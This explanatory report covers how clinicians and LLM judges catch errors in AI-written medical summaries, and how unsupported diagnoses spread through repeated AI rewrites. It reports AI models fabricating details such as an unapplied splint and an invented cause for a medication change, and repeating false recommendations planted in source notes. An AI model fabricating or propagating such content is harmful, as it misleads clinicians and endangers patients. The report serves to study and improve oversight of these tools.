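People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To*, Sun and Sun (2026) describe how a doctor checked an AI assistant's claim. The assistant had supported a diagnosis by citing an abnormality on a spinal scan. The doctor, who had more than 30 years of experience, did not remember the abnormality from the radiology reports and thought the assistant had invented it. He searched the record and found similar wording in a neurologist's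 note. The finding was real, but the assistant had not shown where it came from.

Doctors may also remember less about a patient if they did not write the note themselves. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, raises this concern about AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations. A doctor who remembers less is less likely to notice a mistake without opening the record.

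### Tests of clinicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases for half of the physicians, chosen at random.

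The physicians with flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. It also tested diagnostic advice, which takes medical judgement to check, whereas a reviewer can check a blood pressure average by looking it up.

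*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested a task closer to reviewing a rewrite, though without planted errors. Ten junior doctors at NYU Langone Health edited two accounts of each of 100 hospital stays. The patient's own doctors wrote one, and a tool using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the other. The editors spent ten minutes with the record and three minutes on each edit, without knowing whether doctors or the tool had written the text.

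Eight senior doctors then made 200 comparisons of the edited versions. They found that the AI version had more invented or wrong content in 26% of comparisons, and the doctors' version had more in 9.5%. Most of the differences were slight, and the AI versions were more complete. The editors had changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text.

Nobody counted the errors before editing, so the study does not give a detection rate. The AI drafts may have started with more errors, because the tool worked from summaries of summaries and often confused the order of events. Small and colleagues have since helped to add links from the text to the clinical notes, but they did not measure whether the links help editors find errors.

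### Warnings and withheld advice

Warnings help only if clinicians act on them. In the small CARE study, clinicians corrected flagged errors no more often than unflagged ones. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a better result at Penda, a primary care provider, where a tool checked clinicians' own decisions and showed a red alert for serious problems. At first, clinicians who saw the alerts left 35–40% of these problems unresolved, about the same as colleagues who did not see them. After Penda made the tool more reliable and actively supported its use, the figure fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% for colleagues without alerts.

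A system can also withhold low-confidence output. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), when the AI was wrong, clinicians made the right diagnosis 63% of the time on their own, 53% when they saw the wrong advice, and 62% when the system withheld low-confidence advice. However, withholding advice led clinicians to miss more diagnoses. A summary tool that deleted every low-confidence sentence could cause a similar problem, because some of those sentences would be true and readers would not know they were missing.

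Flags may also make clinicians less careful with unflagged sentences. Sánchez describes a study of ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). On examinations where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers found a median of 71% of these cancers without its prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, had an unusually high number of AI errors, and used images rather than text, but a clinician could similarly take the absence of a flag as a sign that a sentence is safe.

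### When review works

Clinicians catch some errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that a check of 50 AI drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked with the draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to estimate a detection rate, and a treatment that never happened is easier to notice than a changed digit.

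Reviewers can also catch an invented cause. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a simulated patient's summary attributed an increase in the diabetes drug metformin to "worsening control". A clinician with the full record saw that the patient had simply tolerated the lower dose, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test. This invented cause closely resembles "caused by lisinopril".

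*For the record* cites a finding that, in notes produced by speech recognition, human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

Some evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias involved experts doing tasks that matched their work. Three other studies with experts and realistic tasks found a much weaker effect.

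A randomised trial in real care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that physicians had adopted the chatbot's assessments. A program could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had used the chatbot from the notes of those who had not. That makes widespread copying unlikely, but this comparison could easily miss an occasional copied error.

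Review seems most likely to work when clinicians know the patient, have the record open and have time to look things up. Doctors use summaries largely because they lack that time, so a hospital should measure how many errors they catch under its own working conditions. For example, it could plant errors in practice summaries and give doctors three minutes to review each one.

### Monitoring summaries in a hospital

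Ahmad and colleagues used staff review and an LLM judge to evaluate summaries from their cancer-care app, which collects mostly structured data. Nineteen staff at Guy's and St Thomas', an NHS trust in London, compared summaries by Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the patients' data and gave mostly positive ratings. Separately, a Mistral model scored 103 summaries for faithfulness and gave 23 less than full marks.

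The researchers read all 23. Some contained real errors, such as a wrong weight, a completed chemotherapy appointment listed as upcoming, or symptoms described as improving without enough evidence. Others only broke an instruction, such as the one to name the patient in every sentence. Low completeness scores also came mainly from missing names. In one published example, the judge rejected "Nov 21st" because the data had "Nov 21st, 2025", although these appear to be the same date.

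If no one had read the results, the company might have fixed the wrong problems. But Ahmad and colleagues do not report a similar check of the 80 summaries with full marks, so they cannot say how many errors the judge missed. They also could not compare the judge with the staff directly, because the two used different scoring criteria. All the testing took place before launch, so it does not show how the tool performs in everyday care.

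A hospital can also learn from users' reactions to a tool once it is in use. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a chat tool built into an academic hospital's record system and tried to predict which of its answers clinicians would reject. Before the tool answered, a simple statistical model estimated the risk of rejection from the wording of the question, the user's job, the department and the language model in use.

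Over 19 weeks, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.719, meaning that a randomly chosen rejected answer had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen accepted one about 72% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Predictions based only on the question's wording gave about 62%, so knowing who was asking helped.

Rejection is a poor measure of error because a clinician may reject a correct answer for its style or approve a wrong one without noticing the mistake. Only 1,196 of the 74,729 interactions (1.6%) had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers could use 878 of those. Junior doctors used the tool often but rarely gave feedback, while nurses gave it more readily. The predictions can help a hospital decide which answers to check, but they cannot measure the tool's error rate.

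Edit rates are ambiguous too. Medical Economics (2026) reports a trial of an AI scribe in which 94.7% of notes had no serious errors and doctors signed nearly 15% without any edits. Those unedited notes may have been good, or the doctors may not have read them carefully. At NYU, the editors changed less of the AI text even though it ended up with more errors, so fewer edits did not mean greater accuracy there.

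### How an unsupported diagnosis spreads

Suppose a model drafting a visit note for the invented patient adds "possible chronic kidney disease" because of the high potassium result. A busy doctor signs the note, and the error enters the record. A month later, another model summarises the record and repeats the phrase. A checker that counts the note as part of the source record will accept both the diagnosis and its hedge, because the new summary matches the record.

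Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, call this kind of error a diagnostic overcall, meaning a possible diagnosis that an AI documents without support and a clinician would leave out. They tested how it spreads using the free-text notes from 300 hospital stays in MIMIC-III:

1. They chose a diagnosis that did not appear in the patient's record. "Related" diagnoses often occur together with the patient's main illness, and "unrelated" ones rarely do.
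2. A model reworded one passage of a note without changing its meaning. This gave the control version.
3. The same model added the diagnosis to that passage as an unconfirmed possibility. This gave the altered version.
4. A second model wrote a summary of the hospital stay from each version.

The diagnosis counted as having spread only if it appeared in the summary of the altered record and not in the summary of the control. If m is 1 when a summary mentions the diagnosis and 0 when it does not, the rate over N pairs of summaries is

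(1 / N) × Σ m(altered) × [1 − m(control)]

Not every hospital stay gave a usable pair. The table shows the results for 171 to 179 related and 243 to 252 unrelated diagnoses, depending on the model. The last column is an LLM judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of how accurately each model summarised the original records.

| Model writing the summary | Related diagnoses that spread | Unrelated diagnoses that spread | Rated accuracy |
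|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B (main model) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

The two models with the highest accuracy ratings spread the most diagnoses. A model that includes more of the record will probably also include more of the record's errors, so a hospital could make this problem worse by switching to a more highly rated summariser.

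The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and presented it as a confirmed disease in at most 0.6% of pairs. The models were following the prompt, which told them to use only the notes and to preserve the hedges in them.

Overall quality scores did not reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues made 70 comparisons, across all the models and measures, between summaries of altered and control records. Only two showed a difference at the 95% level, fewer than the 3.5 or so expected by chance alone.

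The wording of an insertion may matter. When Nemotron wrote the insertions, the main model repeated only 10.2% of related diagnoses and 8.3% of unrelated ones. Nemotron typically added five or six words, while the original generator added 16, and the model repeated insertions of similar length at similar rates.

### What the clinician's check found

A clinician who co-wrote the paper reviewed 24 pairs of summaries from the main model. He agreed with the LLM judge about whether the diagnosis had spread in 22 of them. But he considered only 14 of the 24 insertions overcalls, and thought most of the others were reasonable given the record. The program had searched for each diagnosis by its official name and a list of synonyms, so it could miss a condition that the notes described in other words.

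The rates of 24.6% and 16.1% therefore include some diagnoses that a doctor might also have suspected. Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls spread, but this proportion can't be used to estimate how often such errors normally spread, because the researchers chose equal numbers of pairs with and without spread. The clinician judged that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. With one reviewer and so few cases, this shows that harm is plausible but doesn't establish how common it is.

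The experiment inserted only one invented error into each altered record, and it used open models that can run inside a hospital. Other research also suggests that models repeat mistakes in their source. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) reports that nine models often repeated a false recommendation planted in a hospital discharge note, such as telling a patient with bleeding from the oesophagus to drink cold milk.

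For structured data, the risk depends on which parts of the record the next summary uses. A program that reads only test results, medications and the problem list will not pick up "possible chronic kidney disease" from a note. But if someone adds the diagnosis to the problem list, the program will treat it like any other entry.

### Five rounds of rephrasing

Repeated rewriting can also remove information gradually. In the earlier MIMIC study by Liu and colleagues, the models then paraphrased their own output, for five rounds in all. After each round, the researchers tested how well programs could predict readmission and assign diagnosis codes from the paraphrases.

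Readmission prediction stayed stable, but coding got gradually worse, sometimes by a large margin, though it never collapsed completely. Once one round drops a detail, later rounds cannot recover it.

Small losses add up over repeated rewrites. If each rewrite kept 95% of the remaining details, five rewrites would keep about 77% (0.95⁵). Real losses may slow after the first rewrite, because the details that survive it may be the ones the model tends to keep.

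The test may understate what a human reader would lose, because the researchers retrained the prediction programs after every round. The programs could adapt to the changed wording, but a doctor reading the fifth version would have had no such training. The stable readmission score also does not show that the text stayed accurate, since a note could lose "possible haemolysis" without changing the patient's predicted risk.

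### Marking AI-written text

A hospital could mark AI-written text in the record. Software could then leave it out when preparing the next summary, or exclude it as evidence for a claim. A claim such as "possible chronic kidney disease" would need support from a test result or a clinician's own entry. If a doctor later found that the claim was wrong, staff could also use the marks to look for other notes that might have repeated it.

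Marks are harder to maintain once people edit the text. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) summarises a study in which physicians used AI text in their final note for 57% of 384 hospital discharges. Such a note can mix the model's sentences with the doctor's corrections, so leaving out the whole note would remove both. Marking each sentence would be more precise, but the mark could disappear when someone copies the sentence into another note.

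A mark also does not show whether the text is correct. In a second experiment, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci added extra notes to the same records. Adding AI-written summaries of earlier notes made the main model's final summaries slightly worse, with more claims absent from the doctor's own summary. Adding copies of human notes that an AI had only reworded made almost no difference compared with adding the original copies. The harm came from what the AI summaries contained, so a rule against all AI-written text would also exclude harmless rewording.

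A mark also won't necessarily make readers more careful. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

Sun and Sun suggest more informative labels that separate what the record documents from what the model inferred and give the type and date of each source. For the invented patient, the label might read "inferred by software from potassium 5.3 mmol/L, 3 March". A doctor could then see which result to check. But the system has to identify the inference first, and a model that presents a guess as a fact may also label it as documented.

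Each new summary should start from the original entries instead of an earlier summary, because a label cannot restore a comment that a rewrite has dropped. The original potassium entry, for example, still contains "possible haemolysis".
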